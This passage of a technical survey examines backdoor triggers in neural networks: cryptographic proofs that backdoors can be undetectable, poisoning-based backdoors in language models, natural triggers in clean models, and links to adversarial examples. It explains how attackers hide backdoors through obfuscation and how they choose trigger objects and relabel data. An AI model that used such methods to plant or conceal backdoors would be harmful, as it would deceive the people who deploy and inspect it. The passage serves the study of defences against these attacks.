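A random input takes 30 or more questions in the original tree with a probability of at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million. The long path is therefore almost certainly in f*, and the defender can flag any input that needs that many questions. In this case, a planted trigger provably leaves a trace in the model's structure, as people who build detectors hope it will in neural networks. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that the backdoor is very rare, and no comparable theorem is known for ordinary networks.

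### When the defender has limited computing power

The voting detector can take exponential time, because the best known prediction method for a general class involves a slow search. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class, it can replace that method, and the defense then runs in polynomial time too.

Christiano and colleagues prove that Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, are too rich a class for any efficient defense. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient method can tell their rewritten versions apart.

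The attacker starts with a function whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without its key. To build f*, the attacker removes just enough of the key to make the answer on x* unpredictable from what remains, then hard-codes the opposite answer for that input. Obfuscation hides the special treatment of x*, and an efficient defender can't recognise the new answer as wrong because both answers look equally random.

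The two functions disagree on one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs, so a defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every game. ARC adds that a defender with the original key could also win easily. An efficient defender without the key can't extract the information needed to find the backdoor, even though that information exists.

### Undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) had already used cryptography to hide backdoors from anyone who inspects a model. They consider a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer.

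They prove two main results, which differ in what the client can see:

- In the *black-box* setting, the client can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If one-way functions exist, the company can add a backdoor to any model, and no efficient method without the key can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ.
- In the *white-box* setting, the client sees all the weights and the training data. For certain networks with one hidden layer, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, under standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems. The company follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

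The white-box result covers a narrow class of models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends it to any training procedure, provided the developer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. The extension requires stronger assumptions and remains purely theoretical.

A backdoor can be computationally hidden and still differ from a natural feature. An encrypted message may look like random characters to everyone without the key, but it still contains a message. The honest and backdoored networks of Goldwasser and colleagues likewise come from different distributions, although no efficient test can tell the two apart. With the airport photographs, by contrast, there is no hidden difference for a key or a faster computer to reveal.

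A newer paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), comes closer to actual sameness. It constructs backdoored networks whose distribution is so close to that of honest ones that even unlimited computing power hardly helps to tell them apart. A secret lets the attacker find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. Honest networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker's advantage is therefore knowledge of a weakness that the honest networks share, which fits the view that a backdoor is defined by what an attacker knows and controls. However, the weakness is not a pattern that forces a chosen label, so the result doesn't directly concern triggers such as the red square.

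### Why poisoned labels can't hide a trigger this way

In these constructions, the attacker controls the model or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who only poisons data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that spectral methods could detect the poisoning.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit. Suppose the trigger is a secret rule that many different sentences satisfy, and the attacker teaches it to a model only by labelling training sentences according to the rule. For the backdoor to work on new sentences, the model has to learn the rule from those labels. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn efficiently, neither the defender nor the model can learn it, so the backdoor won't work on new sentences.

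Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

The theorem assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has examples already marked as triggering the backdoor or not, which in practice might come from an investigation after an attack. A defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has no such examples, so the theorem doesn't contradict Pichler and colleagues.

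### Which results support the feature view

The impossibility results differ in whether the attacked case is actually distinct from the clean one.

| Result | Do the clean and attacked cases differ? | What the defender lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 of Pichler and colleagues | Yes, P₀ and P_b must be far apart | Knowledge of P_b |
| Christiano and colleagues' game, if the attacker chooses f after seeing x* | No | A way to tell which function came first |
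| Obfuscated circuits and the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues | Yes | The key, or enough computing power |

The symmetry in the second row is the strongest support for the claim that triggers are features. There, "original" and "backdoored" describe only the order of events, and the defender receives the same thing either way. But the symmetry disappears if the attacker must commit to f before the trigger is drawn at random, so a trigger can be indistinguishable from normal behaviour but isn't always.

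Theorem 1 supports Khaddaj and colleagues' claim that every defense needs some assumption, but it gives no independent reason to think that triggers are features. If a trigger were the same as a natural feature, P_b could equal P₀, and even a Type 3 detector would fail. Pichler and colleagues exclude that case from the start. Their detector fails because it must work for every possible P_b at once.

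The cryptographic results fit the feature view least well. A function with a hard-coded exception for one input, or a network that responds to a secret key, has something an ordinary model usually lacks. A defender who can't find it has to rely on assumptions about who trained the model and how, such as that the random numbers were generated honestly. Bogdanov and colleagues' networks differ from these cases because the honestly trained models have the weakness too.

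None of these theorems conflicts with the detectors that work in experiments. By Theorem 1, every detector misses at least one attack. Experiments measure only whether a detector catches the attacks in a benchmark, most of which existed before the detector did. Spectral signatures can remove nearly all the poison from one attack and none from another without contradicting the theorem or the benchmark results. Real attackers also need their backdoors to work, which Theorem 1 doesn't require, and many detectors look for side effects of a working backdoor.

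Pichler and colleagues accept that detection succeeds in specific scenarios, but they argue that tests should let the attacker adapt to the defense, not the defense to the attacker. They also object that almost all defenses had been evaluated only on backdoored models. A detector that raised an alarm for every model would get a perfect score on such a test.

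## Triggers found in untampered data and models

A detector that flags a clean model may have found a pattern that actually works as a trigger. Reese and colleagues treat this as a primary concern for backdoor detection. How much it matters to the dispute about triggers depends on how common and how strong such weaknesses are, and whether they come from the data.

### Searching clean models

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the published version of *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched 54 normally trained models for triggers that already work without any poisoning. They looked for triggers of the same form as those in 20 known types of backdoor attack. The models were downloaded from public sources. Forty were image classifiers, half trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10, and 14 classified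 text.

Tao and colleagues count something as a backdoor if it meets four conditions: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger produces the target label, the same trigger works on most inputs, and people would still classify the altered input as before. None of these conditions involves an attacker. The human judgement in the last condition has no formula, so in practice they require the change to be no larger than the one made by the corresponding planted trigger.

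The search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the trigger function g to minimise

L(f(g(x)), t) + k · (d(x, g(x)) / β)ᵇ,

averaged over a small set of clean images. The first term is low when the model f gives the altered image the target label t. In the second, d is the size of the change, β is the limit, and k and b are constants. With b = 10, for example, a change of half the permitted size adds only about 0.001k, while one of twice the permitted size adds about 1,000k. For most attack types, the search used 100 CIFAR-10 images or 300 ImageNet images, and Tao and colleagues then tried the resulting trigger on the full test set.

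A search of untampered models found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65, all of them patches. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model give the target label to 93.82% of 50,000 validation images. In a classifier of film reviews, the word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

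The table gives average success rates for seven of the 11 image attacks on the 20 CIFAR-10 models. The third column covers triggers meant to work on images of any class and averages the highest rate found for each model. The fourth covers triggers that only have to make a model label images of one chosen class as another.

| Trigger type | What it changes | Any class to target | One class to target |
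|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Replaces a few pixels with a fixed pattern | 88.31% | 94.52% |
| Invisible | Adds faint, noise-like changes everywhere | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| Blend | Mixes a semi-transparent pattern into the picture | 86.39% | 94.67% |
| Filter | Changes the colour style, like an Instagram filter | 67.99% | 68.31% |
| Input-aware | Changes pixels chosen separately for each picture | 57.73% | 46.99% |
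| Composite | Replaces half of the picture with another image | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| WaNet | Slightly bends the lines in the picture | 31.50% | 44.50% |

The composite result is the least convincing, despite having the highest rate. If half of a truck picture is replaced with an airplane, "airplane" is a reasonable answer that a person might also give, so the size limit is a poor substitute for human judgement here. The patch results are more convincing because a small patch leaves the rest of the truck visible.

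The search failed most clearly with WaNet, finding no strong natural version of this trigger even though attackers can plant it. Tao and colleagues say that models have no chance to learn WaNet's distortions from clean photographs because such distortions don't occur in the real world.

Their search also found a trigger that none of the 20 attack types covers. It changes the frequencies that make up a picture, which leaves faint marks like raindrops or ripples. It succeeded 89.40% of the time on average across the 20 CIFAR-10 models. Clean models can therefore be vulnerable to triggers outside the known attack types.

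### How much comes from the data

A trigger optimised against one network might only exploit a quirk of that network. Tao and colleagues tested this by searching for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then trying them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The weakest type, a change of style meant to work on every class, changed the predicted class of about half the test images on some models, compared with 10% by guessing.

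Tao and colleagues also trained three models, each on a different random 80% of the training data. Patches made for one model succeeded between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time on the other two, and all the patches consisted mostly of blue pixels. They conclude that the dataset's composition is the primary cause of natural backdoors, and suspect that models learn the same low-level spurious features from it.

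The experiments support a large role for the data, but they don't isolate its effect. Two random 80% samples of a dataset share, on average, 80% of their images, so the three models had seen mostly the same pictures. The first group of models were all convolutional networks, which process images in similar ways and may therefore share weaknesses. A stronger test would be to train the same architectures on unrelated photographs of the same ten classes and check whether the triggers stop working.

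Architecture affects which triggers work. Tao and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares, and compared it with a convolutional network called ResNet-50. Triggers found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. But a trigger found on the transformer, which caused images of dogs to be classified as cats, succeeded 80.40% of the time on the transformer and 72.40% on ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger contained recognisable features of the target class, whereas the ResNet-50 trigger looked like random pixels. The transformer's trigger seems to reflect something in the photographs that both networks learned, while the ResNet-50 trigger may depend more on how ResNet-50 works.

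Training settings mattered less. Retraining one model with smaller batches of images lowered success rates by around 20 points, but most stayed at or above 50%. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data had little effect.

Mandal and colleagues construct harmful patterns from the statistics of ImageNet, whereas earlier methods usually find them by optimising against a victim model or a stand-in for one. They look for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, use statistical controls to discard chance correlations, and only then test the patterns on trained models. The patterns shifted predictions towards specific labels more than generic image corruption did, and they worked across architectures.

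This is better evidence about the cause, because no network's quirks were used to construct the patterns. The effect is probably weaker than that of a typical planted trigger, though. According to an automated summary of the paper, the target label moves up the model's ranking, sometimes into the top few answers, but doesn't consistently reach first place, which an attacker who plants a trigger usually needs.

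### Trigger objects already in the photographs

A dataset can also contain something an attacker could use as a trigger, though the model hasn't yet learned to respond to it. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for everyday objects, such as jeans or a chair, that appear in photographs of many other things. They call these objects "natural backdoor triggers", but the attacker still tampers with the data by changing labels, as in the clean-image attacks described earlier.

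They find suitable objects with a graph:

1. Make each type of object a point, and connect two points if the objects appear in the same photographs. The weight of the connection is the number of such photographs.
2. Look for a central point, meaning an object with connections to many others. One measure they use, betweenness, counts how often a point lies on the shortest path between two others.
3. Ignore connections with a weight below 15. Among the object's neighbours, pick a set of classes that rarely appear together, so that the model won't confuse another object with the trigger.
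4. Keep pictures of these classes without the trigger object as clean examples. Relabel the pictures that contain it with the attacker's chosen class.

In Open Images, a large collection of photographs labeled with the objects in them, jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, high heels, scarves, skateboards, balloons and horses often enough to serve as a backdoor trigger. An attacker could relabel the pictures containing jeans as, say, "umbrella", and a model trained on them would learn to associate jeans with that label.

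The table shows results for Open Images, averaged over the three most central triggers, with 20% of the training data poisoned. "Trigger accuracy" here means the attack success rate.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 79% | 0% |
| Relabelled, classes chosen without step 3's separation | 58% | 63% |
| Relabelled, full method | 72% | 68% |

The 0% matters as much to this dispute as the 68%, because jeans had no triggering effect until someone changed the labels, even though they were in the photographs all along. The method selects objects that are unlikely to become natural triggers, since an object that appears with many classes is weak evidence for any one of them. The source tag on the PASCAL VOC horses, by contrast, was dangerous because it was concentrated in one class. Being common is therefore not enough to make an object a trigger.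 Wenger and colleagues' results show that an attacker may have to add little, but they are not evidence that clean training produces working backdoors.

### One neuron, from no effect to full effect

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse a model simple enough to show exactly when a trigger works without poison. The two classes are clouds of points with the same bell-curve spread, described by a covariance matrix Σ, and with centres at μ and −μ. A single neuron computes

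f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c,

and the sign of f(x) decides the class. Here β is no longer a size limit but the strength of a quadratic term, which responds to one direction u in the input. The attacker adds a trigger αv to a share π of the positive class and labels those examples negative, where v is the trigger's direction and α its strength.

Three numbers describe the geometry, all measured relative to the natural spread of the data. S is the distance from zero to a class centre, αT is the length of the trigger, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the trigger and μ. The trigger is perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes when ρ = 0, and points directly from the positive class towards the negative one when ρ = −1.

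With no poison, training sets β and c to zero, and the neuron scores each input in proportion to μᵀΣ⁻¹x. A positive example with the trigger is x = μ + αv + z, where z is random variation. Its score is therefore proportional to

S² + αSTρ + noise with standard deviation S.

The trigger succeeds when this is negative. Dividing by S gives a success rate of Φ(−S − αTρ), where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve below a. For S = 2 and αT = 4, the neuron classifies 97.7% of ordinary inputs correctly, and the trigger's effect depends on ρ as follows.

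| Alignment ρ | Success without poison | Distance from the negative class's centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 5.7 |
| −0.25 | 15.9% | 4.9 |
| −0.5 | 50.0% | 4.0 |
| −0.75 | 84.1% | 2.8 |
| −1 | 97.7% | 0 |

The distances are in standard deviations, for an average triggered input. In every row, that input starts at the centre of the positive class and ends up 4 standard deviations from it.

Seddik and Seddik say that a trigger with negative ρ "is not a backdoor", because the clean classifier already responds to it and the attacker needs no poison. Their paper is about how much poison an attack needs, so they reserve the term for effects that require some. The last row suggests another reason not to call it a backdoor. At ρ = −1, the trigger moves the average positive example exactly onto the centre of the negative class. As far as the data can show, the altered input is then an ordinary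 member of that class, and the neuron correctly classifies it as negative.

That reason is weaker in the middle of the table. At ρ = −0.5, the trigger succeeds half the time, but the altered input is 4 standard deviations from both centres, so it resembles neither class. The success rate rises smoothly with alignment, so the formula gives no threshold at which an input stops being a misclassified positive and becomes a real negative.

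Poisoning can produce the same success rates through a different mechanism. For a trigger of the same length with ρ = 0, the model's equations give a success rate of about 41% after 1% of the positive class is poisoned, up from 2.3%, if u has adapted to the trigger. Without the quadratic term, the rate is only about 5%. β was zero after clean training, and the poison has created a detector for the trigger, whereas a natural trigger in this model uses the weights that already separate the classes. When ρ is between −1 and 0 and some data is poisoned, both mechanisms contribute, and a single success rate can't show how much each adds.

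Under the model, anything that separates the classes in the data also counts as a legitimate signal. If horse photographs carry a source tag, the tag is part of μ. Adding that tag to a photograph of a car so that it is classified as a horse is therefore not a backdoor by Seddik and Seddik's criterion, even though the classification is wrong.

### Are natural triggers larger, weaker or more like the target?

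Someone who thinks planted triggers are special could accept all of this and reply that natural triggers may have to be larger, succeed less often, or work only by resembling the target class, as with the tennis ball and the antlers.

The evidence on size is mixed. The patch in the ImageNet classifier covered 0.9% of the picture, about a fifth of the 4.6% covered by the planted patch that Tao and colleagues compare it with. But that attacker didn't need to make the patch as small as possible. The white 3-by-3 square from the first section also covers 0.9% of its picture, and other attackers have planted single-pixel triggers, which cover 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image.

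Natural and planted triggers overlap in strength. Natural patches succeeded 75.89% to 95.54% of the time on the 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, and the planted white square succeeded about 74% to 94% of the time, depending on the poison fraction. The comparison favours the natural patches because they could cover more of the picture and were optimised to succeed, while the square is an arbitrary shape. An attacker who also optimised the planted trigger would probably do better. In the code models discussed earlier, planted triggers were stronger than natural ones.

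Resemblance to the target class doesn't separate the two groups either. The vision transformer's trigger showed features of the target class, as EX-RAY predicts for a natural trigger, but the ResNet-50 trigger looked like random pixels. A natural trigger can evidently use features that a person wouldn't associate with the class.

Detectors do respond differently to natural triggers than to planted ones. One detector, STRIP, overlays a suspicious input with many clean images and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same, as it should if a planted trigger dominates everything else. Tao and colleagues set STRIP to reject 1% of clean images and tested it on natural patches meant to work on any class. It missed fewer than 20% of the triggered images on only four of 20 ImageNet models. The researchers explain that natural triggers use normal learned features, which get mixed up with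 similar features in the overlaid images.

However, the same detectors work poorly on the objects Wenger and colleagues planted as triggers. The jeans count as planted because an attacker linked them to the label. STRIP identified 4% of the poisoned data, and activation clustering identified 9.7%. Spectral signatures flagged about 65%, but removing the flagged images and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average. These detectors therefore seem to respond to how artificial and dominant a trigger is, and natural triggers are usually less artificial and less dominant.

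The measured differences between planted and natural triggers in size, strength and detectability are differences of degree, and often small. The remaining difference is how much the attacker can choose. Natural triggers depend on what the data and architecture provide, which is why bent lines work as a planted trigger but hardly at all as a natural one. Some target labels are also easier to reach than others. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) applied a trigger search to clean classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, and the results consistently favoured one class in each, with success rates of 81.42%, 73.66% and 90.48%.

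This limit is looser than the tennis ball example suggests. Tao and colleagues chose their target labels and pairs of classes at random before searching, and found triggers for many of them, though the frequency search failed for two of five pairs. Someone with a copy of a clean model and a few hundred pictures can therefore often make it produce a chosen mistake, but someone who plants the trigger can also choose the pattern that causes the mistake. The closest relative of these natural triggers in older work is the universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that makes a network misclassify most images without aiming for a particular label.

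## How the view relates to adversarial examples as non-robust features

The idea that an attack can exploit a real feature of the data goes back to research on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool networks nobody has tampered with. Most researchers had treated these as aberrations caused by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or by chance patterns in a limited training set. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples can arise because photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. On their account, networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an attacker fools a network by changing them. If the account also fits triggers, a backdoor adds one more feature of a type that image classifiers already use.

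### Useful and robustly useful features

A feature f, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, is ρ-useful if y · f(x) averages at least ρ > 0 over the data, where the label y is +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues then bring in an adversary, who may change an input x by any δ from a permitted set Δ. They call f *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where the minimum is over all δ in Δ. In words, the feature still predicts the label after the adversary has done the worst permitted thing to every input. A *useful, non-robust feature* is useful on unaltered data but has a negative worst-case average, so the adversary can reverse its correlation with the label.

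Suppose a classifier can use two measurements of an image. Measurement A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Measurement B averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. After scaling, A has a usefulness of 0.71 and B of 0.89, so B predicts the label better. If an adversary can shift each measurement by 0.03, A's worst-case usefulness is still 0.69, but B's falls to −1.79, which makes B a useful but non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for normally distributed classes, where the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance, the one that limits the adversary and the one scaled to the spread of the data.

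Standard training does not penalize a network for relying on B. *Adversarial training* replaces each training image with the permitted alteration that the network currently handles worst, so a network that relied on B would have a high loss.

### Learning from images that all look mislabelled

To show that non-robust features predict labels in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could:

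1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. For each image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the image's true class.
3. Alter the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the target class. To a person, it looks almost unchanged.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new classifier on the altered images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

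A person looking at this training set sees frogs labelled "truck" and cats labelled "ship". The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target classes by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new classifier was trained on frog images labeled "frog" only by chance, so it must have learned to recognize frogs mainly from the small alterations.

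With random target classes, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features, because a small alteration might make a frog look very slightly more like a truck. Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate that this leakage adds only a little accuracy. The fixed rule guards against leakage more strictly, because under it visible features lower the score. If every cat in the training set is labeled "deer", a classifier that learned from the visible cats would call cats in the test set deer. The classifier trained under this rule still got 43.7% right.

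The training set resembles a dirty-label attack with a poison fraction of 100%, since each image's label matches a small change to the image rather than its visible content. If someone had instead stamped a differently coloured square on the images for each label, the new classifier would have learned the squares, and it would presumably have done no better than guessing on ordinary photographs, which have no squares. The experiment therefore also tests whether a pattern predicts the classes outside the training set.

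### How the account has held up

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random target classes and 33.4% with a fixed rule. They also studied an exception that Ilyas and colleagues had conceded in a footnote, which is that some alterations fool one network but not others trained the same way from different random starting weights. When Crawford and colleagues trained new classifiers on images with such alterations, accuracy on ordinary images was 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. These alterations exploited blind spots in one particular network, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs.

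To see how common such bugs are, they measured how much each successful attack changed the output of four sibling networks. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 3 (on a scale of 0 to 255), about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network affected the siblings less than a tenth as much as switching to a real image of the target class would. With changes of up to 8, only 0.2% did. So Ilyas and colleagues' account fits stronger attacks much better than the weakest ones.

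By this test, a backdoor trigger is a feature, not a bug. Sibling models trained on the same poisoned images would also learn the red square, whatever their starting weights, but those trained on clean images would ignore it. The trigger therefore counts as a feature only relative to the poisoned training set.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a truly useful feature should help with more than one type of learning. They built sets of images that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of supervised networks, then trained models on them in four ways. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, supervised learning from non-robust features reached 64.5% of the accuracy achieved with the original images. Contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to match altered copies of the same image, reached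 only 7.4%, and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, reached 14.1%. Robust features gave at least 67.2% with every method.

Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor pattern, which can also lead to the desired classification without meaning anything. Their results show that the usefulness of these features depends heavily on what the network is learning to do. But unlike a backdoor pattern, non-robust features help a supervised classifier with new, unmodified photographs, and this is where the comparison is weakest.

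Other researchers look for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied this in small artificial networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. When a network had enough dimensions to keep its features apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded by exploiting the overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, and present their account as a complement to earlier explanations. In their account, the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how each represents it.

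Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. They offer a different explanation for the result of the experiment with relabelled images. In their explanation, the alterations activate overlapping combinations of circuits that are useful for real images, so a new network can still learn something useful from the altered images.

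Researchers still use the definitions. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies them to medical scans, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses them to explain which features a network drops during adversarial training. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features can mislead a network without an attack, and identifies unmodified test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones.

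The claim that photographs contain predictive features that small changes can reverse has therefore held up. Ilyas and colleagues never made the stronger claim, which has not held up, that all adversarial examples consist of such features. The weaker claim is enough for the dispute about triggers, because it means that a pattern can be a legitimate feature even if it is meaningless to people and attackers can exploit it.

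### Where a trigger falls under the definitions

Suppose half of a training set has the label +1 and half −1, and a trigger appears on 1% of the examples, all labelled +1. Let g(x) be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. It has mean 0.01 and standard deviation √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0995, so the scaled feature is

f(x) = (g(x) − 0.01) / 0.0995,

which is 9.95 with the trigger and −0.10 without it. The examples with the trigger make up 1% of the data, the other positive examples 49% and the negative examples 50%. The trigger's usefulness is therefore

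0.01 × 9.95 + 0.49 × (−0.10) + 0.50 × 0.10 ≈ 0.10.

Now let an adversary add or remove the trigger at will. On a positive example, the worst change is to remove it, which makes y · f(x) equal to −0.10. On a negative example, the worst change is to add it, which gives −9.95. The worst-case usefulness is

0.50 × (−0.10) + 0.50 × (−9.95) ≈ −5.0.

By definition, the trigger is a useful, non-robust feature of the poisoned data. Nearly all of the damage comes from adding the trigger, which is what a backdoor attacker does. An adversary who could only add triggers could still bring the average down to about −4.9. In clean data, no example has the trigger, so f(x) is always −0.10. Because the labels are balanced, they cancel out and the feature's usefulness is zero.

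A usefulness of 0.10 is low, since a feature that always matched the label would score 1. The trigger can still decide a prediction because its value is so large when it is present. Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features, and the sign of the sum is the predicted label. For illustration, suppose a classifier gives a weight of 1 to a feature that is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a weight of only 0.2 to the trigger. A negative example scores about −1.02 without the trigger and about +0.99 with it, so the prediction flips. Usefulness doesn't determine feature strength, which is how strongly a network relies on a feature.

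Rarer triggers have lower usefulness and a more negative worst case. For a trigger on a share p of the examples, the same calculation gives a usefulness of √(p/(1 − p)) and a worst case of −1/(2√(p(1 − p))). At p = 0.1%, these are 0.03 and −15.8. The worst case measures how far an adversary can move the feature. An actual attack may achieve much less, because a network may not learn such a rare trigger at all.

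The result also depends on which changes Δ permits. Research on adversarial examples usually permits only small ones, such as changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. An adversary with this limit can't draw or erase a bright square. If f tolerates slight changes of colour, its worst-case usefulness stays at about 0.10, and the same square counts as a *robust* feature. A trigger is therefore non-robust if the adversary can stamp patches on images, but often robust if the adversary can only adjust pixels slightly.

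### Universal perturbations

Universal adversarial perturbations fall between ordinary adversarial perturbations and triggers, because one small perturbation works on many images. If triggers and adversarial examples exploit the same sort of feature, universal perturbations should also contain plenty of predictive information.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested this by repeating the experiment with relabelled images on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training on ordinary adversarial perturbations gave 74.5% accuracy on clean test images, while training on universal ones gave only 23.2%, still better than the 10% expected from guessing. Universal perturbations also fooled other networks less often, which suggests they rely less on features that different networks share.

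Between these extremes, accuracy mostly fell as the same alteration had to work on more images. In one series of runs, it was 74.5% for alterations computed on one image, 57.4% for eight and 19.1% for 256. A new network generally learned less about the classes from alterations that, like triggers, worked on many images.

However, universal perturbations look more meaningful to people. When Park and colleagues magnified these perturbations, they saw shapes like dog heads, birds and the outlines of cars, and the patches that looked most like the target class had the strongest effect on the network. The perturbations also kept some of their effect when moved around the image, while the effect of ordinary ones dropped to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. How recognisable a pattern is to people is therefore a poor guide to how much predictive information it carries.

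These results support only a loose connection between backdoor triggers and non-robust features. Universal perturbations do use some non-robust features, so a pattern that works on many images can still reflect features of the natural data. But most of the predictive signal that makes the account of Ilyas and colleagues convincing disappears as perturbations become more like triggers, and an arbitrary planted square has no predictive signal outside the poisoned data.

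### Adversarial examples of poisoned networks

Backdoor triggers and adversarial examples are more closely related in networks that have learned a backdoor. Sun and colleagues point out that an image with a trigger meets the definition of an adversarial example for the poisoned classifier, because a limited change to the image makes the classifier give a wrong answer. A search for adversarial examples would not necessarily find anything like the trigger, though.

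Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found that adversarial examples made against a backdoored network often have the same effect as the backdoor's trigger. They altered 10,000 CIFAR-10 images slightly so that a network would misclassify them, without aiming for any particular wrong label. The wrong labels were spread almost evenly over the classes when the network was untampered, but in a backdoored network most were the backdoor's target label, whichever of the ten classes the attacker had chosen. The altered images also produced activations similar to those of images with the trigger, although nobody had added the trigger to them.

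We would expect this if the network treats the trigger as a non-robust feature. A search for the easiest way to change the network's answer finds the features most sensitive to small changes, and poisoning has added an especially sensitive one. Niu and colleagues use this connection to remove backdoors by training the network further on its own adversarial examples with the correct labels. This has much the same effect as training on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger.

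But a concentration of errors in one class doesn't prove that a network is poisoned. *Isolate Trigger*, covered in the previous section, found that searches for a single pattern also favoured one class in clean networks. Niu and colleagues found the even spread when they computed alterations separately for each image.

Poisoned networks also respond to patterns other than the one the attacker planted. Sun and colleagues found such patches without the original triggers. The patches' colours usually resembled those of the planted trigger, though not when the trigger was random noise. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports a similar result for networks with defenses applied. In tests covering four types of attack and three defenses, alternative patterns still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even when a defense had reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing.

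The 90% success rate alone doesn't show that the alternative patterns use the backdoor, because adversarial attacks aimed at a chosen label often succeed on clean networks too. Better evidence is that these patterns move the network's activations in the same direction as the original trigger, and that ordinary adversarial methods aimed at the target label can end up in the same region. Together with the results of Niu and colleagues, this suggests that a backdoor and an adversarial weakness can be the same thing inside a network, even when the patterns that exploit them look different.

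### What adversarial training does to backdoors

If triggers were non-robust features in the usual sense, adversarial training should weaken backdoors. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), found that it strengthened them in clean-label attacks. They placed a sticker in the corner of training images of one class, left the labels correct, and trained networks with and without adversarial training. The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. In the table, "robust accuracy" is accuracy on adversarially altered images.

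| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
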